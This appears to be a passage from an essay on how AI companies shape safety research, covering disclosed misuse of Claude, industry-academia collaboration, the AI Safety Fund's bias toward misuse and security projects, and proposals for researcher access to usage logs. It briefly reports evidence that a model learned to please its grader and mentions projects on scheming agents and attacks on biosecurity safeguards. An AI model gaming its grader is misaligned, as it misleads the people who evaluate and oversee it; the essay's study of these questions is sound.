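Companies publish some unflattering findings. Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. Strauss and colleagues cite this report to argue that Anthropic's research hasn't caught up with real misuse. That may be true, but they know about the misuse because Anthropic disclosed it. OpenAI let Apollo publish evidence that OpenAI's training had taught a model to please its grader, whereas a company determined to steer research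 away from its faults would have refused to supply the model.

Working with companies may also improve the research. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an earlier finding that papers co-written by companies and universities are more likely than others to produce new and important knowledge. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few such papers from the companies and universities they studied, so co-authorship between them can't yet have had a large influence on the agenda.

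Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) had mixed feelings about research by companies. Several doubted that it was rigorous and neutral, but the companies' real-world usage data and skilled researchers were too valuable to ignore. One interviewee thought that companies doing risky research should behave more like academics. Another said that people in AI safety have the opposite bias and believe that much of the good work hasn't come from traditional universities.

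These arguments justify giving companies a strong voice in the research agenda, but not the final decision. A company that sees a problem first can decide whether anyone else hears of it, and former DeepMind staff have said that the company held back research showing Google's models performing worse than others. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that in most global scientific problems, the industry that might face regulation doesn't also control the data. Climate scientists, for example, don't need an oil company's permission to measure the air.

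### Whose priorities the two funds follow

Judging by the titles the Frontier Model Forum lists, roughly eight of the AI Safety Fund's 11 second-round projects concern misuse or security, mainly involving biology or cyberattacks. These include a detector for artificial proteins that mimic biological threats and a project on automated attacks against biosecurity safeguards. The other three concern agents that scheme or work in groups. No title mentions misinformation, emotional dependence on chatbots, or errors in medicine and finance.

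This list closely matches the FMF's stated concern with weapons and cyberattacks, so the fund follows its founders' priorities. Governments and many independent scientists worry about the same dangers, so the match alone doesn't show that the companies are steering research. But the companies decided what the fund covers, and they left out several of the harms for which people are already suing AI developers. A company can use a test for weapons knowledge to show regulators that it is responsible, while a careful study of whether its chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier could be used against it in court.

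The Alignment Project follows the priorities of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) more than any company's. It funds work in mathematics and learning theory that a lab wouldn't fund to improve next year's product, and OpenAI gave this independence from labs' plans as a reason for contributing. One project comes fairly close to the neglected questions. AISI says the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time, and what such a system should remember or deliberately forget. Their work is theoretical, though, and doesn't examine how ChatGPT affects its users.

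Companies and the British government may both underrate the harm AI does in ordinary use, and a fund they run together won't correct a bias they share. Research agendas set elsewhere can help. In May 2026 Singapore's government convened an international meeting on safety research, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI safety institute, none of which belongs to the FMF.

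More grants alone wouldn't fill the gap, because researchers need records of real use to study it. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to these records. Companies would release event logs, protected so that nobody could identify a user, and note which model version produced them. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection in return. With this data, a university group could check whether people who talk to a chatbot every night become more dependent on it, without needing a company to approve the question.
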